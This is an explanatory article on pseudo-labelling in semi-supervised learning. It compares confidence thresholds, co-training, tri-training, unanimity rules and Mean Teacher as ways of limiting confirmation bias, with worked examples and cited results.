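# Pseudo-labelling by ensemble agreement in semi-supervised learning, and the risk of confirmation bias

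## What is pseudo-labelling, and why use more than one model for it?

Pseudo-labelling is a method for training a classifier when people have labelled only a small part of the data. A model trained on the labelled examples predicts labels for the unlabelled ones, and training then continues using some of these predictions, called pseudo-labels, in place of human labels. Because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong label, many versions use several models, or several past states of one model, and keep only the labels on which they agree. The main risk is that a model trained on its own mistakes becomes more certain of them, which researchers call confirmation bias.

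### The semi-supervised setting

Pseudo-labelling is a form of semi-supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a model on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. The aim is a more accurate classifier than the labelled examples alone would produce. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) gives 1 to 10 per cent as a typical labelled share. Labelled data is scarcer because each label may take a specialist's time, while photographs and scans are easy to collect in bulk. *A survey on semi-supervised learning* (Van Engelen and Hoos, 2019) names computer-aided diagnosis and drug discovery among the fields where labels are expensive.

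Unlabelled examples show only how the inputs are distributed, p(x), whereas a classifier has to estimate the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x). They are therefore useful only if p(x) carries information about p(y|x). *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), the opening chapter of a textbook edited by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, sets out the assumptions under which it does. The smoothness assumption is that two nearby points in a densely populated region have the same label. The low-density assumption is that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few examples. This second assumption is plausible for handwritten digits, because an image on the boundary between "0" and "1" would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people seldom write.

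Van Engelen and Hoos use news articles to show how a label can spread through unlabelled data. A classifier may learn from its labelled articles that the word "neutron" indicates physics, but still be unable to classify an article on particle accelerators that lacks the word. In the unlabelled articles, "neutron" often appears alongside "quark", and "quark" alongside "particle accelerator". Through these links, the physics label can spread to articles unlike any in the labelled set.

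Unlabelled data can make a classifier worse when the assumptions fail. Van Engelen and Hoos describe a comparison of eleven algorithms on eight data sets, where accuracy rose substantially on some sets and fell on others. They suspect that many more such failures go unreported because of publication bias. Results have been better for image classification with neural networks. In a 2018 comparison they also describe, accuracy fell only when the unlabelled images came from different classes than the labelled ones.

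The oldest way to use the unlabelled examples is self-training, in which a model repeatedly labels data and learns from the result. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that used its own output instead of a teacher, and found that it never converged to the optimal detector but performed almost as well in practical cases. This machine already had the essential feature of self-training, although Van Engelen and Hoos date the method from Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*. In 1998 Blum and Mitchell introduced co-training, in which two classifiers label examples for each other. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied the idea to deep neural networks under its present name. Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, describe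 most later techniques as improvements on Lee's. The four best methods in their comparison each exceed 96 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with only 4,000 labels. Researchers now also apply the idea to language models, which can train on the answer that most of their own attempts reach.

### One round of self-training

A round of self-training has five steps:

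1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to predict a label for every example in the unlabelled pool.
3. Select the predictions that pass some test of reliability.
4. Move those examples, with their pseudo-labels, from the pool to the training set.
5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged set, and return to step 2.

The loop stops when the pool is empty or when no remaining example passes the test. Most of the design effort goes into step 3. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-Training* that a classifier that accepts all its own predictions in the first round performs exactly as it did before.

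Yarowsky's work on the word "plant" is an example of this loop. The task was to sort 7,538 occurrences of the word into two meanings, a living thing and a factory. Yarowsky started with two clue words, labelling the 82 occurrences near "life" as the living thing and the 106 near "manufacturing" as the factory, which left 7,350 unlabelled. A classifier trained on the 188 labelled examples found further clues, such as "animal" for the living thing and "equipment" for the factory. It then labelled the rest, and each example whose probability exceeded a threshold joined the training set for the next round. An example returned to the unlabelled pool if later evidence lowered its probability below the threshold.

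Across twelve ambiguous words, the finished classifiers were right 96.5 per cent of the time, against 96.1 per cent for the same algorithm trained on hand-labelled text. The comparison slightly favours self-training, because the 96.5 per cent relied on an extra rule that a word tends to keep one meaning throughout a document. Without that rule, the same classifiers, which took their seeds from dictionary definitions, reached 94.8 per cent. Starting from only two clue words, as in the "plant" example, gave 90.6 per cent, and starting from a list of informative neighbouring words that a person had quickly labelled gave 95.5 per cent.

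### Hard labels, soft labels and the combined loss

A neural network used for classification typically outputs a probability for each class. Suppose its output for one photograph is 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. A hard pseudo-label changes the highest probability, cat, to 1 and the others to 0. A soft pseudo-label keeps all three probabilities.

The choice between hard and soft labels affects what the network learns. Under the usual training loss, cross-entropy, the correction to each class's score is proportional to the target probability minus the predicted one. With the hard label, the differences are +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, so training pushes the network further towards cat. With a soft label from the same network looking at the same photograph, every difference is zero and the network does not change. Soft labels therefore need something to make the target differ from the prediction,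 such as a second model or random noise on the input. According to Kage and colleagues, most methods use hard labels because they encourage confident outputs.

Lee's method folds the whole loop into a single loss function with two terms:

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + α(t) · (1/n′) Σ ℓ(y′, f(x′))

The first term is the average loss ℓ over n labelled examples, comparing the network's output f(x) with the true label y. The second is the same average over n′ unlabelled examples, with the hard pseudo-label y′ in place of the true label. Lee recalculated the pseudo-labels at every update and used no confidence threshold, so the second term included every unlabelled image. Instead, the weight α(t) limited the pseudo-labels' influence early in training. In the basic version, it stayed at zero for the first 100 passes through the data, then rose steadily to 3 by pass 600. If the weight is too high, the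 pseudo-labels disrupt learning even on the labelled examples, and if it is too low, the unlabelled data contribute nothing.

Lee tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Pseudo-labels cut the error rate from 21.89 to 16.15 per cent with 100 labelled images, and from 3.72 to 2.80 per cent with 3,000. The gain at 100 labels is well outside the margin of error of 1 to 1.5 points. But Lee also used 1,000 further labelled images to choose some of the training settings, which someone with only 100 labels could not do.

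The learning method inside the loop explains why these gains can occur despite the warning from Amini and colleagues about accepting every prediction. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* notes that self-labelled data have no effect on the solution if training only minimises the number of mistakes, whereas a method that maximises the distance between the boundary and the examples will push the boundary away from the unlabelled points. Cross-entropy with hard labels works more like the second kind, since the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain, even after the predicted class is already on top. Lee similarly explains that pseudo-labels favour a boundary through sparse regions, which is where the boundary should be if the low-density assumption holds.

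### Why confidence is a weak filter

The simplest test for step 3 is a confidence threshold, where a pseudo-label is accepted if the top probability is at least a set value, such as 0.95. The reasoning is that a classifier makes most of its mistakes close to its decision boundary, where its probabilities are less extreme. The threshold is hard to set, though, because a low one lets in wrong labels, and Amini and colleagues argue that a very high one relies too heavily on a confidence measure that the small labelled sample may have biased. The best value can also change from round to round. Some methods instead accept a set share of the most confident predictions and raise that share as training proceeds.

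All these variants rely on correct predictions having higher confidence than wrong ones. Van Engelen and Hoos note that decision trees generally produce poor confidence estimates. The standard training procedure for trees favours small groups of examples that share one label, so a tree can assign near-certain confidence based on only a few examples. Neural networks can also give unreliable estimates. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, observe that a network's output probabilities are not usually accurate outside its training data, which initially excludes the unlabelled examples.

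Lee measured the entropy of the network's predictions, which is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and about 2.3 when it spreads it evenly over ten digits. After training on 600 labelled images, the average entropy on test images was 0.0317, close to complete certainty, yet networks trained this way got 8.57 per cent of test images wrong. Adding pseudo-labels reduced that error to 5.03 per cent. It also cut the entropy on the unlabelled images to about a fifth, but this is weak evidence that the pseudo-labels were right, because training on hard pseudo-labels pushes the network towards certainty whether or not they are correct.

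In this field, confirmation bias is a model's tendency to fit its own wrong pseudo-labels and grow more certain of them. The term comes from psychology, where it describes people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Tarvainen and Valpola used it early on in semi-supervised learning, for a network that generates its own training targets.

### Agreement, coverage and purity

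Tarvainen and Valpola argued that better targets reduce the risk of confirmation bias, and that an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several predictors, produces better targets than a single network. Laine and Aila had made the same case in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, where the ensemble consists of one network's outputs at different points in its training. Kage and colleagues describe the hope that separate models will fail independently. A second model that makes mistakes on different examples can expose a confident mistake by the first.

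Agreement is the share of ensemble members that give an example the same label, and unanimity is full agreement. For any selection rule, coverage is the share of unlabelled examples that the rule accepts, and purity is the share of accepted pseudo-labels that are correct. The following invented example has six unlabelled images and three models, with model A's confidence in brackets.

| Image | True class | Model A | Model B | Model C | Agreement |
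|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat (0.99) | cat | cat | 3/3 |
| 2 | dog | dog (0.93) | dog | dog | 3/3 |
| 3 | fox | dog (0.97) | dog | dog | 3/3 |
| 4 | fox | fox (0.71) | fox | cat | 2/3 |
| 5 | dog | cat (0.96) | cat | dog | 2/3 |
| 6 | cat | dog (0.55) | fox | cat | 1/3 |

Four selection rules give these results:

| Rule | Images accepted | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label from model A | 1–6 | 100% | 3/6 = 50% |
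| Model A, confidence at least 0.95 | 1, 3, 5 | 50% | 1/3 = 33% |
| At least two models agree | 1–5 | 83% | 3/5 = 60% |
| All three models agree | 1, 2, 3 | 50% | 2/3 = 67% |

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority raises purity from 60 to 67 per cent but discards the labels on a third of the images. One of the two discarded labels, on image 4, was correct. Unanimity has the same coverage as the confidence threshold here but twice the purity, because model C's disagreement removes the confident mistake on image 5. All three models make the same error on image 3, so even unanimity accepts it.

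In practice, the column of true classes is missing for unlabelled data, so coverage can still be counted but purity has to be estimated. Amini and colleagues describe one approach for majority-vote classifiers. It computes an upper bound on the share of all unlabelled examples that are both accepted and wrong, divides that bound by the coverage, and picks the threshold that minimises the result. The result is an upper bound on the error rate among the accepted labels, which is one minus the purity. The method works best when the majority vote is wrong mainly on examples where it was close, and image 3 is the kind of case that breaks this condition.

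The trade-off between accuracy and coverage can be much sharper in real data. Yarowsky checked the rule that a word keeps one meaning within a document against 37,232 hand-labelled examples. When a word occurred more than once in a document, it had the document's majority meaning 99.8 per cent of the time. But only about half of the occurrences had another in the same document, and the rule gave no label for the rest.

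## How do several models choose which unlabelled samples to add?

The rules in the six-image example only determine which pseudo-labels to keep. An algorithm also has to specify which model trains on them. In self-training, a model trains on its own pseudo-labels. Methods with several models usually pass labels from one model to another, so that each can learn something it did not already predict. These methods differ in how they keep the models distinct and in whether a second model has to confirm a label before any model trains on it.

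### Two feature sets, two classifiers

In co-training, the classifiers differ because each uses different information. Blum and Mitchell (1998) developed the method in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* to classify web pages using two kinds of text, the words on the page and the words in links to it. They call each kind a view, and assume that either view would be enough to classify a page if there were plenty of labelled data. For instance, the phrase "my advisor" in a link suggests that the link leads to a faculty member's home page. A classifier trained only on link text can use such phrases to find probable faculty pages, and a classifier trained only on page text can then learn which words those pages contain.

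In their experiment, the algorithm ran as follows:

1. Draw a pool of 75 unlabelled pages at random.
2. Train one classifier on the page text of the labelled examples and another on their link text.
3. Let each classifier pick the one page in the pool that it most confidently labels positive and the three that it most confidently labels negative.
4. Add these pages, with their pseudo-labels, to a labelled set that both classifiers share.
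5. Refill the pool with eight random pages and return to step 2, for 30 rounds in total.

The page classifier and the link classifier each add the samples they label with high confidence, whether or not the other agrees. A confident mistake by either one therefore enters the training data of both, and it stays there because no later step removes a label.

Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four universities. The task was to identify course home pages, which made up 22 per cent of the pages. They set aside 263 pages for testing and gave the algorithm labels for only 12 of the rest, which left 776 unlabelled. The algorithm could add at most 240 of these over 30 rounds, a coverage of about 31 per cent. The error rates below are averages over five random splits of the data. The combined classifier multiplies the probabilities from the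 other two classifiers.

| Training | Page text | Link text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Co-training halved the error of the page classifier but hardly changed that of the link classifier. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links may contain too few words to classify pages accurately. Combined, the two classifiers made roughly 13 mistakes per test set instead of 29, which is a large improvement, but on a single task. The experiment also did not compare co-training with ordinary self-training, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from exchanging labels and how much from adding pseudo-labels at all.

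Their theory also assumes that the two views are independent once the class is known, and few data sets meet this condition. An alternative, which Du, Ling and Zhou call single-view co-training, is to train different classifiers on one set of features.

### Two classifiers label an example for a third

Tri-training (Zhou and Li, 2005) needs neither two views nor confidence scores. It trains three classifiers with the same learning algorithm on the same features, and makes them differ by giving each its own bootstrap sample of the labelled data. Each sample consists of n random draws, with replacement, from the n labelled examples. Each classifier therefore sees some examples several times and misses a different 37 per cent or so.

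The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw three bootstrap samples of the labelled set and train a classifier on each.
2. For each classifier, collect the unlabelled examples on which the other two agree, with the label they agree on.
3. Apply an acceptance test to this batch, and shrink the batch at random if it is too large to pass.
4. Retrain the classifier on the original labelled set plus its accepted batch.
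5. Return to step 2 until none of the classifiers changes, then classify new examples by majority vote.

Each classifier's batch starts empty in every round, so an example drops out if the pair no longer agrees on it. In co-training, by contrast, labels are permanent.

Each classifier trains on a batch chosen using only the other classifiers' predictions. In the six-image example, models A and B agree on images 1 to 5, so all five would go to model C, with a purity of 60 per cent. Image 5 shows the disadvantage. It is a dog, and model C had labelled it correctly, but A and B both label it a cat, so retraining would push C towards their mistake.

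Tri-training depends on its three classifiers being different. Søgaard (2010) points out in *Simple semi-supervised training of part-of-speech taggers* that with three identical classifiers, it is the same as self-training. Any two classifiers then always agree, and the label they give the third is the one it would have predicted anyway.

### When is a larger batch worth accepting?

A larger batch gives a classifier more to learn from but also brings in more wrong labels. Zhou and Li's acceptance test weighs these effects using a result about training labels corrupted by random noise, from *Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987).

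Suppose each training label is wrong with probability η < 1/2, and the learner picks the candidate rule that fits the most labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates the result that the number of examples m needed for an error of at most ε then grows in proportion to 1/(ε²(1−2η)²). The formula also contains the number of candidate rules and the allowed probability of failure, but these stay the same from round to round.

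Rearranging the result shows that the guaranteed error ε falls whenever m(1−2η)² rises. This quantity works like an effective number of clean examples. A hundred examples count as 100 if every label is right, 64 if 10 per cent are wrong, 25 if 25 per cent are wrong, and 0 if 50 per cent are wrong.

The test follows in three steps:

1. Let w = ηm be the expected number of wrong labels. The effective number of examples is then (m − 2w)²/m.
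2. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, this number rises when m grows and also when w falls. A round is therefore sure to improve the guarantee if it has more examples than the previous one and fewer expected wrong labels.
3. The original labelled set is the same in both rounds, so only the batches matter. If the previous batch had n₁ examples with error rate e₁, and the new one has n₂ examples with error rate e₂, the conditions are n₂ > n₁ and e₂n₂ < e₁n₁.

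Written as ratios, the conditions are:

e₂/e₁ < n₁/n₂ < 1

The error rate has to shrink by a larger factor than the batch grows. Suppose the estimated error falls from 0.15 to 0.10 while the batch grows from 200 examples to 260. The error ratio of 0.67 is below the inverse size ratio of 0.77, so the round passes, and the expected number of wrong labels falls from 30 to 26. If the batch grew to 320 examples, the inverse size ratio would be 0.63 and the round would fail, because the expected number of wrong labels would rise to 32.

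When the test fails, tri-training can draw a random subset of the batch that is just small enough to pass, which here means 299 of the 320 examples, with 29.9 expected mistakes. This works only if the subset is still larger than the previous batch. Otherwise the classifier skips the update for that round.

The test is stricter than the bound it is based on. The effective size is 98 for the previous batch of 200, 166 for the batch of 260, and 205 for the rejected batch of 320. By Angluin and Laird's formula, the rejected batch is the best of the three, even though it contains two more expected mistakes than the batch of 200. Some extra caution may still be sensible, because the formula assumes that mistakes are random. Classifiers tend to make the same mistake on many similar examples, and a learner can pick up such a pattern much more easily than random noise.

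The error estimate is a more serious weakness. Zhou and Li estimate the pair's error as the share of wrong labels among the original labelled examples on which the pair agrees. This estimate will usually be too low because the classifiers were trained on the same labelled set. In the first round, about 86 per cent of the labelled examples appear in the bootstrap sample of at least one member of the pair, and retraining uses all of them.

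Underestimating the error by a constant factor would do no harm, since the factor would cancel out in the ratio e₂/e₁. The test becomes unreliable when retraining makes the classifiers fit the labelled set more closely without making them more accurate on other data. In the example above, if the true error stayed at 0.15 while the estimate fell to 0.10, the accepted batch of 260 would contain about 39 wrong labels instead of 26. If the pair makes no mistakes on the labelled set, the estimated number of wrong labels is zero and a batch of any size passes. Large neural networks often fit a small labelled set perfectly, so the test is least useful for them. Separate labelled examples would give a better estimate, but labelled examples are scarce in semi-supervised learning.

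*PresenceSense* (2014) adapts this argument to detecting a person's presence from electricity use, and *Disagreement-based co-training* (2011) uses Angluin and Laird's result to select confident predictions from an ensemble of different learning algorithms. Versions for language processing often drop the test. The algorithms listed in Søgaard's paper and in *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift* (Ruder and Plank, 2018) accept every example on which the pair agrees.

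### Selecting examples that the third classifier gets differently

Much of an ordinary tri-training batch consists of examples that the third classifier already labels the same way as the other two, so they change it little. Tri-training with disagreement keeps an example only if two classifiers agree on its label and the third predicts a different one. Søgaard reasons that a classifier should improve where it is weak, and that too many easy examples could distort its training data.

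Each accepted example may be more useful for training because its label contradicts the classifier's current prediction, but that prediction may be correct. In the six-image example, this variant would pass only images 4 and 5 to model C. The pair corrects C's mistake on image 4 but gives it a wrong label for image 5, which C had classified correctly, so purity falls from 60 per cent under ordinary tri-training to 50 per cent.

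Søgaard tested ordinary tri-training and the disagreement variant on part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The classifiers were decision trees that corrected the output of an existing tagger. The data contained 44,472 labelled words and 1,170,811 unlabelled ones. Both methods raised accuracy from 97.15 to 97.27 per cent. In their largest rounds, ordinary tri-training added an average of 1,170,811 words per classifier and the disagreement variant added 173.

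This saving is large, but the first of those averages equals the entire unlabelled pool. Every pair must have agreed on every word in that round, so the three trees were giving identical labels and tri-training had become self-training. Self-training scored almost the same, at 97.26 per cent. The result is good evidence that more than a million easy labels were unnecessary here, but weaker evidence that agreement between two classifiers is a good way to choose training labels for a third, since the classifiers hardly differed.

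Ruder and Plank found a clear disadvantage when the unlabelled data came from a different source than the labelled data. They trained neural networks to tell positive from negative product reviews in one category, such as books, and applied them to another, such as kitchen equipment. The table gives the average accuracy over twelve such transfers.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labelled source data only | 76.14% |
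| Self-training | 77.35% |
| Tri-training with disagreement | 77.58% |
| Ordinary tri-training | 79.05% |

With the disagreement rule, most of the advantage over self-training was lost. Ruder and Plank suggest that the rule may not help when the domains differ strongly. One likely reason is that the pair makes more mistakes on unfamiliar data, and the rule selects the examples the models disagree on, where those mistakes are most likely. The easy examples it discards may also be useful here, because they contain vocabulary from the new category.

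### Sharing one network to reduce the cost

Tri-training needs three models and a prediction from each for every unlabelled example. Ouali and colleagues note that this takes a great deal of computation with neural networks. One way to reduce it is to consider fewer examples, as Ruder and Plank did for the traditional methods by sampling 10,000 candidates in each pass. The three models can also share most of their layers.

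In Ruder and Plank's shared version, called multi-task tri-training, one network computes the features and three separate output layers turn them into predictions. The risk is that the output layers become copies of each other. To prevent this, the training loss includes a penalty on two of them:

‖W₁ᵀW₂‖²

W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two output layers, and the double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared entries of the product. The penalty is zero when the weight vectors of one layer are at right angles to those of the other, so it encourages the two layers to rely on different features. The third output layer trains only on pseudo-labelled examples from the new domain.

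The shared version needed about a third of the memory and trained five to six times faster. Its average accuracy on the reviews was 79.15 per cent, almost the same as that of three separate models, but the separate models did better on part-of-speech tagging. Adding a confidence threshold didn't help the separate models, whereas Ruder and Plank call it essential for the shared version. This may be because agreement between output layers that share features is weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between separate networks.

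Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Tri-net for Semi-Supervised Deep Learning*, applied a similar design to images, with one shared module and three output modules. They made the modules differ at the start by adding random noise to each one's training labels, a technique called output smearing. Modules that label examples for each other tend to become alike, so tri-net also fine-tunes them on the labelled data to restore some diversity. It then removes pseudo-labels that prove unstable. Tri-net reached an error rate of 8.30 per cent on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, which was a strong result in 2018, but the best methods in the comparison by Kage and colleagues make fewer than half as many errors.

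A technique called Stochastic Consensus learns a probability distribution over the weights of the final classifier instead of a fixed set of weights. It draws several classifiers from this distribution and selects unlabelled examples according to how consistent the classifiers' predictions are. The classifiers all use the same features, so adding more takes little extra computation, but comparing their predictions cannot reveal a mistake that comes from those features.

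### Unanimity among models trained in parallel

Some methods keep their models fully separate and accept only the pseudo-labels that all of them select. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (Ding, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule for entity alignment, which means finding entries in two databases that refer to the same thing, such as a Chinese and an English entry for one city. The databases are knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. The training data are known matches, and a pseudo-label is a newly proposed match.

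Ding and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wrong match. In a conflict, one entity has several partners, at least one of which must be wrong. In a one-to-one error, an entity has only one partner, but it is the wrong one.

Conflicts can be detected without knowing the correct matches, so a matching procedure can rule them out. The method divides a total weight equally among the unmatched entities in one graph, then distributes it over the entities of the other graph in the way that minimises the overall difference in features and neighbours. A pair becomes a candidate only if it receives more than half of the share of an entity in the smaller set. No entity can give more than half of its share to each of two partners, so conflicts cannot occur.

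One-to-one errors are harder to detect, so the method uses an ensemble of three models, trained in parallel from different random starting points. Only pairs that all three models propose join the training set. Ding and colleagues chose separate models over an ensemble of one model's past outputs because using past outputs would make each round depend on the errors of earlier rounds.

On a Chinese–English data set with 15,000 known matches, 30 per cent of which served as training data, a simple rule that accepted every pair below a distance threshold let conflicts and one-to-one errors build up over the rounds. The full method removed all conflicts and greatly reduced one-to-one errors. However, this comparison changes both the matching procedure and the ensemble, so it does not isolate the effect of unanimity.

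The three models are also not fully separate, because after each round they all train on the same enlarged set of matches. Accepted matches stay in that set, so if all three models make the same mistake once, they all keep training on it. In tri-training, by contrast, each classifier has its own batch of added samples.

### Setting the number of pseudo-labels by overlap

Agreement can also control how many pseudo-labels a model uses, as well as which ones. *Adapt, Agree, Aggregate* (Abdolali, Zakerian and colleagues, 2025) does this for graphs of scientific papers, where each node is a paper, each link is a citation and the task is to predict each paper's class. The method trains k graph neural networks, each on a version of the graph with a different random set of links removed. The networks classify a paper using its own words and those of the papers linked to it.

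For each network i, let Hᵢ be the set of documents whose predicted class has a probability above a threshold θ. The method then computes the overlap of these sets:

S = |H₁ ∩ H₂ ∩ … ∩ Hₖ| / |H₁ ∪ H₂ ∪ … ∪ Hₖ|

S is the number of documents on which every network is confident, divided by the number on which at least one is. If these numbers are 300 and 400, S is 0.75 and each network trains on a random three quarters of the documents it is confident about. When the networks are confident about different documents, S is small and they use few pseudo-labels.

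The overlap also adjusts the threshold after each pass through the data:

θ(new) = θ(old) + α · (S(old) − S(new))

With α = 0.1, a rise in overlap from 0.60 to 0.75 lowers the threshold by 0.015, so more documents qualify.

S has two problems as a measure of reliability. First, it compares which documents the networks are confident about, not which classes they predict, so a document that all the networks are confident about counts towards the overlap even if half of them predict a different class from the rest. Second, lowering the threshold can raise the overlap by itself. Once every document qualifies for every network, S equals 1 whatever the quality of the predictions. Rising overlap may therefore be partly a result of the falling threshold that it is supposed to justify.

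In the last stage, a final network trains on every document to which all k networks assign the same class, even if their confidence is low. Abdolali and colleagues include the low-confidence documents because graph networks are often less confident than their accuracy warrants, so a confidence threshold would discard many correct labels.

They tested the method on three citation networks, Cora (2,708 documents in seven classes), CiteSeer (3,327 in six) and PubMed (19,717 in three). The table shows accuracy in per cent as the parts of the method are added step by step. The rows for versions of the method are averages over ten runs.

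| Version | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard graph network, no pseudo-labels | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |
| One network with pseudo-labels | 82.98 | 71.67 | 75.82 |
| Ten networks, fixed threshold of 0.95 | 85.47 | 73.02 | 79.35 |
| Ten networks, adaptive threshold | 85.47 | 73.84 | 80.29 |
| Full method, with overlap-sized subsets | 85.37 | 74.36 | 80.59 |
| Best competing method | 84.5 | 74.83 | 81.3 |

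The full method beats its competitors on Cora and comes close on the other two datasets. Most of the gain over a single network comes from using an ensemble. Sizing the subsets by overlap changes accuracy by −0.10, +0.52 and +0.30 points compared with the adaptive threshold alone, which is about as much as the results vary between runs. On PubMed, the single network with pseudo-labels did worse than the standard network without them. This is consistent with confirmation bias, although the two figures may come from slightly different set-ups.

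Abdolali and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, training the final network only on documents where all the networks agreed and were confident. This raised the purity of the pseudo-labels from 90 to 98 per cent but lowered the final accuracy from 85.40 to 84.20 per cent. They attribute the drop to a narrower training set, since the confident documents were less spread out than those the networks agreed on and added less new information.

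### Comparing the rules

Another rule is to average the members' probabilities and accept the top class if its average is high enough. Unlike a vote, an average reflects how certain each member is. Suppose one model gives "cat" a probability of 0.98, while two others give "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.55. A majority vote chooses "dog", but "cat" has the higher average, at 0.63. The first model's greater influence helps if it has good reason to be certain, but does harm if it is overconfident.

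If every member must agree, coverage also falls as the ensemble grows. For example, if members choose between two classes, are each right 90 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, three of them agree on 73 per cent of examples, but ten agree on only about 35 per cent. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so their coverage is higher, but some of the additional agreement is on wrong labels.

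The table compares the rules for three members, with coverage figures for this idealised case.

| Rule | Coverage | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 73%, and lower with more members | Three models, or one shared network with three outputs | One dissenting member can block an error, but members grow alike if they all train on the accepted labels |
| Majority vote | 100% with two classes, lower with more | Same as unanimity | An error passes if two members share it |
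| Averaged probabilities | Depends on the threshold | Same as unanimity, and less if the members are past outputs of one model | One overconfident member can outweigh the others |
| Two label for a third | 82% for each learner | Three models, each retrained on its own batch in every round | Separate batches help keep the learners different, but an error passes if the pair shares it |

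## How does a single model act as an ensemble over time?

Training several networks in parallel multiplies the computation required. A single network can also supply different predictions for the same image, because its output changes as training proceeds and as random noise varies. Three methods published in 2017 turn these varying outputs into training targets. The Π-model compares two outputs produced under different noise at the same point in training. Temporal ensembling averages a network's outputs over past epochs (full passes through the training data). Mean Teacher averages the network's weights instead.

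All three give every unlabelled example a soft pseudo-label rather than accepting some examples and rejecting others, so coverage is always 100 per cent. In each, a single weight controls how much all the pseudo-labels count.

### Two noisy passes: the Π-model

In the Π-model, which Laine and Aila introduced in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, the network processes each image twice per update. Each pass uses a different random shift of the image, different added noise and a different dropout pattern. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, here half of those in certain layers. The two passes give two lists of class probabilities, z and z̃, and the loss on a batch B is:

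L = −(1/|B|) Σ log zᵢ[yᵢ] + w(t) · (1/(C|B|)) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̃ᵢ‖²

The first sum covers only the labelled images in the batch, and zᵢ[yᵢ] is the probability of the true class. The second covers all the images, and C is the number of classes. This second term is a form of consistency regularisation, which penalises a model during training for giving different predictions to altered versions of the same input.

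Suppose the first pass gives 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and the second gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Both passes favour cat, but noise makes their probabilities differ. The squared differences add up to 0.08, and training reduces this penalty by pulling the two outputs together. The penalty does not depend on which class is correct, so it can be zero even if both passes give a fox a 0.9 probability of being a dog.

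### Why the unsupervised loss starts small

The weight w(t) has to rise slowly. Laine and Aila found that otherwise the network easily gets stuck in a solution that does not classify the data meaningfully, probably because it can remove the whole penalty by giving every image the same output. Only the labelled images counteract this, and with 4,000 labels among 50,000 images, a batch of 100 contains about eight of them.

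Laine and Aila therefore raise the weight over the first 80 of 300 epochs, in proportion to exp(−5(1−T)²), where T rises linearly from 0 to 1. The weight reaches 6 per cent of its maximum after 20 epochs, 29 per cent after 40 and 73 per cent after 60. The labelled images dominate the early updates, as in Lee's method, which uses a similar schedule.

Tarvainen and Valpola kept the 80-epoch schedule for Mean Teacher, but tried giving the network two output layers, one for classification and one for consistency. An extra penalty kept the two layers' outputs similar. With a moderately weak penalty, the slow start seemed unnecessary, but a very weak penalty made the results worse.

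### Averaging predictions: temporal ensembling

A target from one noisy pass is itself noisy. Temporal ensembling replaces the second pass with a running average of the network's earlier outputs for the same image. After each epoch t, it updates a stored vector Zᵢ and computes the next target from it:

Zᵢ ← αZᵢ + (1 − α)zᵢ

z̃ᵢ = Zᵢ / (1 − αᵗ)

This is an exponential moving average (EMA), in which older values lose weight by a fixed factor at each step. Laine and Aila set the factor α to 0.6. The division corrects for Z starting at zero. After one epoch, Z is 0.4 times the first output, so its entries sum to 0.4, and dividing by 1 − 0.6 makes them sum to 1 again. After two epochs, the corrected target gives the first output a weight of 37.5 per cent and the second 62.5 per cent. There is no target during the first epoch, so w(t) is zero.

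The network now processes each image once per epoch instead of twice, which makes training about twice as fast. In exchange, the method has to store a vector for every example.

When predictions for an example differ between epochs, the example stays in training with a softer target. If the outputs alternate between cat and dog, their average gives the two classes nearly equal probability, and training pushes the network towards uncertainty. Laine and Aila suggested also tracking the variance of each output, so that more certain predictions could be given more weight, but left this to future work.

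### Averaging weights: Mean Teacher

Temporal ensembling updates each target only once per epoch, so on a large dataset a new prediction takes many steps to affect training. Tarvainen and Valpola solved this by averaging the weights. Their student is the network in training, with weights θ, and their teacher is a second copy with weights θ′:

θ′ₜ = αθ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θₜ

Each training step has three parts:

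1. The student and the teacher process the same images under different noise.
2. Gradient descent changes the student's weights to reduce its classification loss and the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.
3. The formula above moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's.

The method needs no table of stored predictions, so it also works when new data keep arriving.

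The averaged network is often more accurate than the latest one. Each update uses only a small batch, so the weights jump around a good solution, and averaging cancels some of these jumps. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, studied averaged networks that had no influence on training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the averaged network outperformed the latest one throughout training and was already accurate after a few epochs. They see this early accuracy as a key reason averaged teachers work. Using the average as a teacher also improves training. When Tarvainen and Valpola computed the average but did not train the student on it, learning was slower and overfitting began earlier.

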